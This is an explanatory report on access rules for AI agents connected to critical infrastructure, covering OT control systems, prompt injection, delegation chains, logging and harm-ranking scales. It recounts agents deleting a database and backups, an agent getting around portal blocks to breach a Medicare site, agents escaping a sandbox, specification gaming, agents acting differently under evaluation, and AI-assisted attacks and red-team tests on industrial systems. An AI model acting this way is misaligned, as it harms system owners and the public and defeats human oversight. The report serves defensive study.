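# Tiered access rules for AI agents connected to critical infrastructure

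## AI agents, industrial control systems and access control

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity grids, waterworks, payment networks, hospitals and air traffic control. Computers have monitored and controlled much of it for decades, and some operators now connect AI agents to those computers. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, without a person directing each step. Tiered access rules set out what such an agent may do. They rank each infrastructure system by the worst harm that its failure or misuse could credibly cause, and they rank the agent's actions from reading a measurement up to disabling a safety device. The rules require more safeguards as either rank rises and prohibit some combinations of system and action.

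Much of the machinery in critical infrastructure is operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. NIST, the US standards agency, reports in its 2023 guide to OT security that all sixteen sectors the US government counts as critical infrastructure use OT. Early OT ran on special hardware with its own protocols and was isolated from other networks. Operators have since moved to ordinary computers and connected them to business systems, so OT now resembles office IT and has lost much of the isolation that protected it. But it still acts directly on the physical world. A wrong setting in a pump controller can flood a street, and restoring a backup will not undo the damage.

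### One measurement and one command

A simple industrial control system might run the pump that fills a town's water tank. This example is invented, but it uses standard components that NIST describes. A sensor in the tank measures the water's depth and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer in the pump house. Engineers have stored a target depth, called the set point, in the PLC, along with the rule for reaching it. The PLC compares the measured depth with the set point. If the water is too low, the PLC signals an actuator, in this case the switch on the pump's motor, and the pump starts. When the water reaches the set point, the pump stops. This cycle is called a control loop, and it repeats without human involvement, every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

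Operators in the control room also need the depth. They monitor and control a waterworks' tanks and pumps across a district through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a system for equipment spread over many sites. A central server polls each pump house at a fixed interval, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and the depth appears on the operator's screen, called a human-machine interface. A database called the historian stores past values. Site-wide planners use them to see which pump is wearing out, and the office network receives a copy for billing and trend reports.

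Commands travel the other way, from the operator to the PLC. Suppose the operator expects a hot afternoon and raises the set point from 3 metres to 3.5. The SCADA server passes the new set point to the PLC, which stores it and uses it from the next cycle on. The operator has changed when the pump will start, rather than starting it directly, and the new set point stays in force until somebody changes it again.

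An engineer with wider rights can also change the alarm thresholds or rewrite the PLC's logic. The protection functions form a further layer. They are independent devices or programs, such as relays or interlocks, that force a process into a safe state when it crosses a limit. In the water tank, a float switch might cut the pump before the tank overflows, regardless of the PLC's output.

NIST's list of incidents that an OT system may face includes unauthorised changes to commands and alarm thresholds, and interference with safety systems, which could endanger lives. It also includes false information sent to operators, which may lead them to take the wrong action. An agent that only reports and advises can therefore also do damage if operators act on false information it gives them.

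### The Purdue levels

Engineers usually describe this chain with the Purdue model, which has six levels, from the sensor up to the head office. Mathezer's *The Purdue Model* traces it to Purdue University in the early 1990s, where its designers wanted to set out good practice for linking industrial control systems with business networks.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the same levels to show where AI is or could be used in infrastructure. Nine government agencies from seven countries issued this joint guidance in December 2025. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart, in collaboration with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, Cisco and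 several security companies contributed. The guidance's version of the levels comes from *Controlling network access to ICS systems* (Santander Pelaez, 2023). The table lists its examples of AI use, some established and some only potential, beside the parts of the waterworks.

| Level | What it holds | In the waterworks | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Depth sensor, pump switch | Source of data for training predictive models |
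| 1 Local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC in the pump house | Small ready-made models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 Local supervisory | SCADA and operator screens for one process | The operator's screen | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
| 3 Site-wide supervisory | Historians and support systems for a site or region | Historian, maintenance planning | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
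| 4 Business networks | Office computers at a site | Billing, trend reports | Language models and agents in business workflows; analysis of OT data alongside IT data |
| 5 Enterprise networks | Company-wide services | Head-office email, staff records | As at level 4 |

Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast or a warning, are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer prompts in ordinary language, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from lower levels. Agents are mentioned by name only at levels 4 and 5.

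The line between levels 3 and 4 separates OT from IT. It matters because devices at lower levels control the process more directly and have fewer defences of their own. Companies once kept the two sides completely disconnected, with an "air gap" between them. Mathezer finds that the gap rarely exists today because managers want live data from the plant. Firewalls and a buffer network control the traffic instead. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data outward and the AI system has no standing access to the plant.

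The Purdue model was not designed as a security standard, and some engineers think it is outdated. In a 2019 debate that Mathezer recounts, Brad Hegrat argued that the merging of IT and OT had made the model obsolete. Joel Langill conceded that this was probably true of its network architecture but defended the layering, which shows how the parts are supposed to work together.

The critics have a point about agents, since the level at which a program runs is a poor guide to what it can reach. An agent on an office laptop runs at level 4, but if the laptop's owner has a remote connection to the SCADA system, the agent has one too, as Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* points out. Suppliers are also building AI into field equipment, and CISA and its partners expect devices with AI features for "engineering and modifying control". Rules based on an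 agent's level would miss both cases, so they have to be based on what the agent can do.

### Fixed automation, chatbots and agents

Waterworks already have equipment that acts without human approval, such as the programmable logic controller (PLC) in a pump house. An AI agent differs in that it works out the steps itself. With fixed automation, engineers do this beforehand, writing into the program what to monitor, which values are acceptable and what should happen when a value leaves the range. Another engineer can read that program and tell what the PLC will do if the tank runs low.

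An agent can be given a goal, such as cutting this week's electricity bill for pumping, without anyone writing out the steps. It may look up the tariff, query the historian, draft a pumping schedule and send new set points. Next week, with much the same data, it may do the job differently. Part of this variation is deliberate, since developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output.

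A chatbot runs on the same kind of model as an agent but only produces text. If the operator asks it why pump 2 starts so often, it answers, and she decides what to do about the pump. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, makes the same distinction. It says that generative AI makes content for people to use, whereas an agentic system connects a model to tools and data so that it can plan and act.

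The December 2025 guidance defines AI broadly enough to include ladder logic, the rule diagrams engineers have long used to program PLCs. It therefore concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, which CISA and its partners consider harder to integrate safely. They write that language models in particular "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

It is hard to say how many agents already work on such systems. ASD's ACSC and its partners say agentic AI is increasingly used across critical infrastructure and defence. According to Manufacturing Business Technology, which gives no figures, most plants have not formally deployed agents inside OT, but engineers may have installed them on their own machines. Both accounts could be right, in which case some operators have agents they never approved within reach of their control systems.

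### Access control, with a badge and a door

Access control determines what each user may do on a system. When an accountant holds her badge to an office door reader, for example, the system first identifies whose badge it is (authentication), then checks whether that person may open this door at this hour (authorisation). The building manager assigns permissions to roles rather than to individual employees, so any cleaner can open the offices after six and any accountant can open the archive by day. This is role-based access control. Least privilege means giving each user only the permissions its task needs, so a cleaner who works on the second floor cannot open offices on the fifth.

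NIST also recommends that roles in operational technology (OT) follow least privilege, but practice has lagged well behind. In a 2023 search of the public internet, Santander Pelaez found 499 openly accessible operator screens, almost half of which used remote-viewing software with no authentication.

Delegation means that a person or service passes on part of its authority, within stated limits. Suppose an accountant lends her badge to a courier and asks him to fetch one box from her office. She has authorized him to enter only that room and take only that box, but the badge opens every door she can open, and the log records her name instead of his.

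In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The agent then becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy. The term originally described a trusted program with wide permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. An agent that works inside an engineer's logged-in session is exposed to this kind of misuse because it can act with the engineer's permissions.

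### Three different risks

People discussing AI and infrastructure often don't distinguish between an attacker who uses AI, an operator's agent that makes a mistake, and an operator's agent that an outsider manipulates.

Attackers use their own AI, to which the operator has granted no access. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, describes attackers who use AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers. Security specialists interviewed for Alspach's *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) say that obscurity used to partly protect operational technology (OT), because attacking it took rare expertise, and that AI now supplies some of that expertise to both attackers and defenders. Roundtables and interviews cannot measure how far this has gone, but the remedies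 are mostly ordinary cyber defences, such as patching and separating networks.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands, and the missing safeguard was a confirmation step. ASD's ACSC (2026) reported a smaller case in which an agent completed its user's task by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. Neither case involved infrastructure, but an agent with write access to set points could fail in the same way.

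Someone other than the operator can manipulate the operator's agent into acting for them. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to company machines. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent's permissions allow it to delete the logs, and nothing checks whether the employee is authorized to request the deletion.

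The US Department of Homeland Security made similar distinctions in its 2024 guidelines for infrastructure. IBM's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* summarises the categories as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. They came from a CISA analysis of AI risk assessments across the sectors, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The categories fit agents only loosely, because attacks on AI systems also include attempts to interrupt an AI service or evade a detection model, neither of which requires an agent.

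Access rules for AI agents mainly address mistakes and manipulation. They do less against an attacker's own software because they govern permissions granted by the operator, and that software has none unless it takes over something that does. A single limit can protect against both mistakes and manipulation. For example, a separate device that rejects any set point above 3.8 metres will block an order for 5 metres whether the agent misread a tariff or followed text planted by an outsider. Such a limit is part of an operating envelope, which is the range of values, rates of change and totals within which an automated action may run, enforced outside the agent. The causes of mistakes and manipulation still need separate work, since testing an agent on genuine inputs reveals little about how it responds to deceptive ones.

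### What exists now

Most official texts on the subject are advisory. CISA and its partners state in a disclaimer that following their December 2025 guidance is voluntary. They recommend, among other things, a tested fallback to manual control or conventional automation when the operator removes the AI. The infrastructure framework that Homeland Security released in late 2024 is also voluntary, and Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) noted that no comprehensive regulation existed at the time. The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter in tone, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but it is also advisory.

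Binding rules cover parts of the problem. Electricity companies in North America must control network access to their control systems under the NERC CIP standards, and several sectors rate their systems by the harm a failure could cause. Technical standards for AI are less helpful because, according to CISA and its partners, the international ones mostly suit office IT. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency issued guidance on "zero trust" for operational technology, an approach that assumes a breach and continuously verifies users, devices and communications. The agency cautions that old equipment may not support the necessary controls, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*.

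Work on agents specifically is at an earlier stage. A centre within NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents in February 2026, and David Soto, security chief at Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) also lists a NIST initiative on agent standards, the EU AI Act and a new Chinese policy on agentic AI among the measures companies should watch. For now, each company largely sets its own agents' permissions, and the PocketOS case suggests that the results are uneven.

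No official body appears to have adopted a cross-sector scheme that ties an agent's permitted access to the harm it could do. This report therefore uses an illustrative scheme assembled from published scales. It gives each infrastructure system a harm rank from H1 to H4 and sorts actions into five classes, which are reading (A1), recommending (A2), acting inside fixed limits (A3), changing limits, logic or configuration (A4), and changing or disabling a protection function (A5). The scheme prohibits some combinations of rank and class. It assigns every other combination an access tier from T1 to T4, which is the set of safeguards that must be in place before the agent may act. For the water tank, an agent that reads the depth falls in A1, and one that could switch off the float switch would fall in A5.

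## Why existing access controls fall short when the user is an agent

Engineers designed access control for people and conventional programs, and it works because administrators can count on both to behave in certain ways. Few administrators write these expectations down because they hold well enough for an accountant or a backup script, but most of them do not hold for an agent.

### What access control assumes about its users

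An employer lets an accountant into the office each day because it assumes that her intentions are much the same as the day before. A grudge or a bribe can change a person's intentions, but seldom within minutes. An agent's purpose depends partly on what it has just read, so a single document can redirect it. An agent can also take a shortcut that meets its stated goal but defeats the goal's purpose, which is known as specification gaming. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a reboot.

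Many controls also rely on people being slow. A finance department can review the day's transfers in the evening because a clerk makes only a few dozen. An agent could make thousands by then, and the joint guidance warns that agents can outpace the people who monitor them. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a laboratory test by Booz Allen, a consultancy. In one run, a model went from breaching a mock factory's perimeter to acting inside its control zone in just over 16 minutes. That model was acting as an attacker, but an operator's own agent could make mistakes as quickly.

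Employers vet people before giving them access, and those who abuse it can lose their jobs or go to prison. The nearest thing to vetting an agent is testing it, but ASD's ACSC and its partners caution that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Punishment has no real counterpart for agents, and the developer, the operator or the person who gave the agent its task has to answer for what it does.

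A backup script can't be punished either, but it does the same thing each time, so administrators have been able to be careless with its permissions. A script may have permission to delete every file on a server, and this does no harm as long as its code never uses that permission. The code is in effect a second limit, much narrower than the permissions. An agent lacks this second limit because it may use any permission it holds if doing so seems to help. According to the joint guidance, even identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because the agent's context and surroundings change. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of later behavior for an agent than for a script.

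None of these weaknesses is entirely new. Fraudsters deceive clerks every day, and security engineers were writing about confused deputies decades before language models. But a deceived clerk can do only limited damage in a minute, and nobody can talk a backup script into anything, whereas an agent can be as easy to deceive as the clerk while having the speed and permissions of the script.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

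Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The developer's rules, the user's request, web pages and tool replies all enter the same context window, which is the text the model can process at one time. Developers train models to prioritize the rules and the request, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the model guarantees.

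Every source of outside text is therefore a possible way in for an attacker. ASD's ACSC and its partners mention web searches, emails and tools that return instructions along with their results. At a waterworks, a contractor's maintenance notes or a supplier's manual could be used the same way. The agencies recommend filtering and validating what an agent reads, but expect such controls to only partly mitigate the common risks.

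An access check will not catch an injected instruction, because the agent has logged in with valid credentials and is entitled to make the request. The check identifies the agent but does not determine whose instructions it is following.

The joint guidance illustrates the consequences with a hypothetical procurement agent. A company lets the agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, one the company had considered low-risk, and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

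Companies usually have one employee deal with suppliers and another approve payments, so that fraud requires two people. The procurement agent does both jobs, so the company loses this safeguard without anyone having decided to remove it.

In the case of the patching agent, an employee persuades the agent to delete firewall logs while installing an update. The employee types the request into the ordinary channel, with no planted text, so even a perfect filter against prompt injection would make no difference. The missing safeguard is a check on the employee. That check requires the employee's identity to be passed along with the request, and an agent that does everything under its own name does not pass it along.

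### Stale permissions and chains of agents

Checking permissions takes time, so many systems check once, at the start of a session, and reuse the answer. This is reasonable for a person, because an accountant who logs in to do the accounts is probably still doing them half an hour later. An agent may read forty documents in that time, and any of them could change what it is trying to do.

ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The company has connected a third-party scheduling component to it without properly reviewing the component's privileges. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on permissions granted at start-up and calls account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds,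 which are poorly isolated from the first. The attacker needs no new permissions because the system still accepts the ones it granted earlier.

Delegation between agents makes the problem worse, even without an attacker. Suppose a waterworks operator asks a planning agent to cut the week's pumping costs but keep the tank that serves the hospital above 3 metres. The planner passes the scheduling to a second agent and rewords the task, leaving out the condition about the tank. The second agent trusts the planner, receives its permissions, and cannot tell that a condition is missing, so it lets the tank fall to 2 metres on the cheapest night of the week.

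In this invented example, the handover passed on the authority but not the condition. Software copies a digital access token exactly, but a model rewrites a condition stated in prose and may lose it at each further handover. False information can also spread through handovers. In one of the agencies' scenarios, overloaded agents start inventing results, and agents further down the chain accept them as true.

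Operators may not know how long the delegation chain is, because some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task. The agencies advise against letting agents delegate without approval unless each grant expires and leaves a record of who delegated what.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Most access checks evaluate one request at a time. Suppose a waterworks lets an agent raise a tank's set point by up to 0.1 metres per command, and its engineers consider anything above 3.8 metres unsafe. Starting from 3 metres, the agent can reach 3.9 with nine commands, each of which passes the check. Or suppose the agent has permission to take pump 1 out of service for maintenance, and the same permission for pump 2. Operators know not to do both on a hot afternoon, but nobody has written that rule into the permissions.

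ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may chain actions in unanticipated sequences, turning minor errors into major ones. Banning each harmful sequence is hardly practical. With 50 permitted commands, an agent can produce 2,450 sequences of two different commands and 117,600 of three. Most are harmless, and whether a given sequence is harmful may depend on the weather or on which pump is under repair. Limits on the result, such as a tank's maximum level, are much easier to write.

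Individually harmless reads can also add up to sensitive knowledge of a plant. One pump's running hours are of little use to an outsider, but an agent that has read the data historian, the maintenance plans and the network diagrams holds a fairly complete description of the plant. According to the joint guidance, agents tend to accumulate sensitive data in this way, which makes them attractive targets.

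### What the logs record

After an incident, investigators check the log to see which account did what. If an agent was working in an engineer's session, its actions appear under the engineer's name. If it had its own account, as in the procurement case, the log shows a trusted agent doing its normal job of approving payments. ASD's ACSC and its partners expect such legitimate-looking entries to delay detection. Monitoring software is of limited help because it flags departures from normal behaviour, which is hard to define for an agent that may do the same job differently every week.

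More logging only partly solves the problem. The agencies point out that an agent's long chains of reasoning fill the log with repetitive, loosely structured text, which makes the important line hard to find. They also describe a wrong payment that results from a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent working together. Each agent acts within its limited scope and holds part of the record, so investigators struggle to determine which one caused the error. Rerunning the task may not help, because the agents may act differently the second time.

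The patching agent could remove the evidence. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete logs.

### Industrial protocols and shared logins

Much industrial equipment cannot even tell one account from another. Engineers designed older protocols such as Modbus (1979) for closed networks. In the original version of Modbus, a command includes no proof of who sent it, and a controller carries out any correctly formed command it receives. Secure versions of several protocols exist, but controllers often stay in service for decades, and replacing one can mean stopping the process it runs.

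Several operators in a control room may also share one account at a console, partly so that nobody has to type a password in an emergency. An agent connected through that console looks to the rest of the system like whoever is on shift.

Booz Allen's laboratory test imitated a manufacturing plant, with real controllers, a SCADA platform and a robotic arm. One model found that a single SCADA gateway held open, already authenticated sessions to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Because the controllers trusted the gateway, anyone who could use it could command them all. An operator who connected an agent through such a gateway to adjust one pump would in practice give it access to all fourteen devices, whatever its written permissions.

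The models met all eight attack objectives set by Booz Allen. The firm advises clients on security and designed the test itself, so its results need independent confirmation. It also had the models pause for human approval before anything physical happened. One controller did reject a stop command at first, and in one run an equipment setting blocked a remote motor start. Local limits like these don't depend on knowing who sent the command, although the models often found a way around them.

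### Attackers with their own AI

Attackers have already used commercial AI to look for a way into a water utility's control systems. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. In January the intruder entered the office network of the utility that serves Monterrey, and apparently had no interest in the control systems until Claude singled out a gateway to them. The gateway was protected by a single password, but attempts to get past it failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the intruder reached the control systems. Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, concludes that AI saved the intruder time and expertise but supplied no new capability against industrial equipment. In October 2026 Frenos, another security company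 with a commercial interest in such findings, published tests of how well ten models plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also counted as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. These figures are hard to check because Frenos did not name the models. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that Frenos gave the models information about the target, the initial access and the possible actions, then judged the plans in a simulator. Frenos itself acknowledged, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, that the plans sometimes skipped necessary steps or assumed privileges the models lacked, and that the tests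 did not show that AI can find a target or carry out an attack without human direction. However, Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its co-founder told Sabin that a better one might have raised the scores.

### Agent incidents in 2026

The best-known failures of 2026 came from agents that were doing ordinary tasks or being tested. No agent took control of physical equipment in any of the four cases below.

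IT Brew dates the PocketOS deletion to May. The loss of the backups suggests a second gap besides the missing confirmation step, since the same agent could evidently access both the production database and its backups.

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the portal, where it retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials. The deputy prime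 minister called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual protections of its public models, and the dated portal let a visitor without an account or password reach its internal files. Nobody noticed the breach at the time. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that investigators would examine why government systems had not detected it. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and notified the government on 10 September. It wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later.

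This agent was not an attacker's tool, but Services Australia, which runs the portal, had never given it a task or any permissions, so rules for an operator's own agents would not have covered it. The case is still relevant to those rules because of how the agent responded to being blocked. According to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the portal's blocks were telling it "no" and it found a way around them. Most employees who are blocked from a system assume that they are not supposed to use it. An operator cannot rely on an agent to assume the same, at least not one running without its usual safeguards.

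In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that they had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Early accounts, such as Scimex's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*, described a single agent, but ITPro later described more than one. The difference matters because an access system that checks each agent separately has no rule for several agents working together.

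ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant had reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The system evidently did not enforce its own time limit against the agent, and nobody had to approve the removal. In a notice issued the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as an example of specification gaming and recommended that a person review and approve what agents do, particularly where other people or outside services are involved.

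Four cases cannot show how common such failures are. IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent, but the figure combines data exposure, disruption and financial loss, and does not measure how serious they were. The absence of a physical accident is not very reassuring, because few plants have formally put agents in a position to cause one, and the Medicare breach did not become public for three months. The Medicare agent and the gym assistant both got around a rule to finish a task. The consequences were modest because one system held aggregate statistics and the other held gym bookings.

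## Ranking infrastructure by the harm its failure could cause

Access rules have to start with the system an agent can reach and the worst that could happen there, because an agent that ignores a dose limit could kill a patient, while the same error in a gym's booking system only deprives somebody of a place in a class. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) similarly recommends defining the unacceptable consequences before deciding whether to use AI in an infrastructure function at all.

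### Five attributes of a harmful failure

Severity is the most obvious attribute. A billing error costs money, a burst water main floods cellars, and a drug overdose can kill. The number of people affected is a separate attribute. A dosing error by an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, can harm one patient, while a chlorine-dosing error at a waterworks can harm a town.

A ranking also has to compare how long the harm takes to become irreversible with how long people need to notice the fault and stop it. Suppose a water tank has 0.8 metres to spare and the pump raises the level by 0.2 metres an hour, so the tank will overflow in four hours. If an engineer needs an hour to notice the alarm and another to drive to the pump house, she arrives two hours before the overflow. But an infusion pump running at ten times the right rate delivers an hour's dose in six minutes, so a nurse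 who checks every half hour may come too late.

People could come to need more time to respond to a failure. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour and leave fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. If an agent replaces a system's night shift, that system may then deserve a higher rank, even though its pumps and pipes are the same.

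Reversibility is how far people can repair the harm afterwards. An operator can change a wrong set point back in seconds, and a company with separate backups can restore a deleted database, but nobody can reverse a death. Spread is the tendency of one failure to cause others, as when a long power cut stops water pumps and mobile phone masts. AI adds some dependencies. Pendleton and colleagues point out that it needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and that the companies supplying these increasingly use AI.

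This list leaves out likelihood because nobody has good figures for how often an agent will make a particular mistake in a control room, and any figure could change with the next model. The worst credible harm depends mostly on the plant, which engineers understand much better than they understand the agent.

### What the existing scales measure

The North American electricity grid has a detailed scale of this kind. NERC, the body that writes the grid's reliability standards, rates control computers as high, medium or low impact, according to what their loss, compromise or misuse could do to the grid. Under NERC's *CIP-002-8*, the high rating covers computers in the control centres that coordinate reliability across a region, and in those that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts (MW) of generation. Some control centres for important lines and power plants also rate high.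 The medium rating covers, among others, computers associated with

- power plants of at least 1,500 MW,
- transmission equipment that runs at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more,
- systems that automatically disconnect 300 MW or more of demand to save the rest of the grid.

Computers at the remaining plants, substations and control centres that the standard covers rate low.

Under the 1,500 MW rule, NERC rates a computer at a large power plant as medium only if generating units share it and it could disrupt at least 1,500 MW of their capacity within 15 minutes. In a plant with three 600 MW units, a computer that runs all three would meet this test, but one that runs a single unit would not.

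NERC rates control centres for transmission lines on a points system. Each line between 300 and 499 kV counts for 1,300 points and each line between 200 and 299 kV for 700, with fewer points for smaller lines. A centre with more than 6,000 points is rated medium. Leaving aside NERC's other criteria and exclusions, a centre with five 345 kV lines scores 6,500 and is rated medium, but with four 345 kV lines and one 230 kV line it would score 5,900 and be rated low. Any threshold would separate some similar centres in this way, and NERC chose this one after a field test, according to FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026). FERC, the US energy regulator, approved the standard in March 2026, but it cannot take effect before a package of related standards, which Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) expects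 in 2028. The older version, 5.1a, has the same 1,500 MW threshold for generation control centres, according to Power Magazine.

Safety engineers use safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, from the international standard IEC 61508. A SIL specifies how much a single safety function, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, must reduce a risk. The factor is 10 to 100 for SIL 1, and each further level multiplies both ends of the range by ten, reaching 10,000 to 100,000 for SIL 4 (IEC, 2022). For functions that act only when something goes wrong, Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* translates these factors into failure probabilities. A SIL 1 function may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times that the plant needs it, and a SIL 4 function between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000.

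For functions that work continuously, the scale uses dangerous failures per hour. SIL 4 means a rate between one in 100 million and one in a billion. HSE, the British safety regulator, accepts no claim of a rate below one in a billion, which is about one dangerous failure in 114,000 years of operation.

A higher SIL does not necessarily mean a worse accident. In IEC's example, an accident that kills one person would happen about once in 10 years without protection. A SIL 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 makes it a once-in-800-years accident, but it would still kill one person. The level also depends on what other protection the plant has. If the risk of an explosion must be reduced by a factor of 5,000, a safety function working alone needs SIL 3. If a mechanical relief valve already provides a factor of 100, the function has to provide only the remaining factor of 50, so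 SIL 1 is enough even though the explosion is the same.

Another standard, IEC 62443, has security levels 1 to 4, which look similar but grade protection by what IEC calls "the strength of a potential adversary". According to *IEC 62443 SL Mapping* (OT Security Notes, 2026), level 1 protects against accidental errors, level 2 against people with few resources, such as disgruntled employees, level 3 against organised crime, and level 4 against states. Strictly, each part of a network has seven levels, one for each kind of requirement, such as authentication or data confidentiality. Engineers might write them as (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), where the fourth number, 1, means that confidentiality matters little there.

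Engineers consider risk when they choose a target security level, but the levels describe attackers. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* notes that this makes it hard to compare cyber risks with a company's other risks, and that many companies define levels by consequence instead. The problem is worse for agents, because an agent that misreads a tariff and drains a tank has made an accidental error, which belongs at level 1 no matter how many people lose their water.

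Medicine and aviation have their own classifications. The US Food and Drug Administration puts medical devices in classes I to III, depending on how much regulation a type of device needs to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Aviation engineers follow DO-178C for software on aircraft and DO-278A for ground systems such as air traffic control. Both set assurance levels that rise with the harm a failure could do to a flight, and developers have to check software more rigorously at higher levels. In finance, central banks and securities regulators wrote the international principles for financial market infrastructures to cover payment, clearing and settlement systems that matter to the whole financial system, but the principles do not rank those systems by harm.

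### Why the grades do not convert

| Scale | What it applies to | What determines the grade |
|---|---|---|
| NERC high, medium, low | Computers that control the grid | Size and role of the equipment |
| SIL 1 to 4 | One safety function | Risk reduction the function has to provide |
| IEC 62443 levels 1 to 4 | Part of a network, or a link between parts | Strength of the attacker |
| US device classes I to III | A type of medical device | Regulation the device needs |
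| DO-178C and DO-278A levels | Software in the air or on the ground | Effect of a failure on flight |
| Financial market principles | Payment and settlement systems | No grades |

A single power plant can have three of these grades at once. In a hypothetical 400 MW gas plant, NERC's criteria would normally make the computers low impact, because the grid can run without the plant's output. The function that stops the turbine from spinning too fast might need SIL 3, because a turbine that flies apart can kill people nearby. The owner might choose security level 2 for the network because it doesn't expect an attack by a state. All three grades can be correct, and no formula converts one into another.

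Even the scales that measure consequences differ in which ones they count. NERC's criteria cover the reliability of the grid, so a death inside the plant does not affect the rating. DO-178C concerns the aircraft and the people on it. A pump's medical device class is the same whether a hospital owns one or four thousand. A company running an agent across a hospital and its backup power supply would find no common unit in these texts for comparing the two.

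### Harm ranks H1 to H4

The illustrative scale has four ranks. It borrows the idea of ranking by consequence from the grid and aviation scales.

| Rank | Worst credible harm |
|---|---|
| H1 | Cost and nuisance |
| H2 | Local loss of service, or an injury that people can still avert |
| H3 | A death, or a regional outage |
| H4 | Many deaths, or failures that spread across infrastructures |

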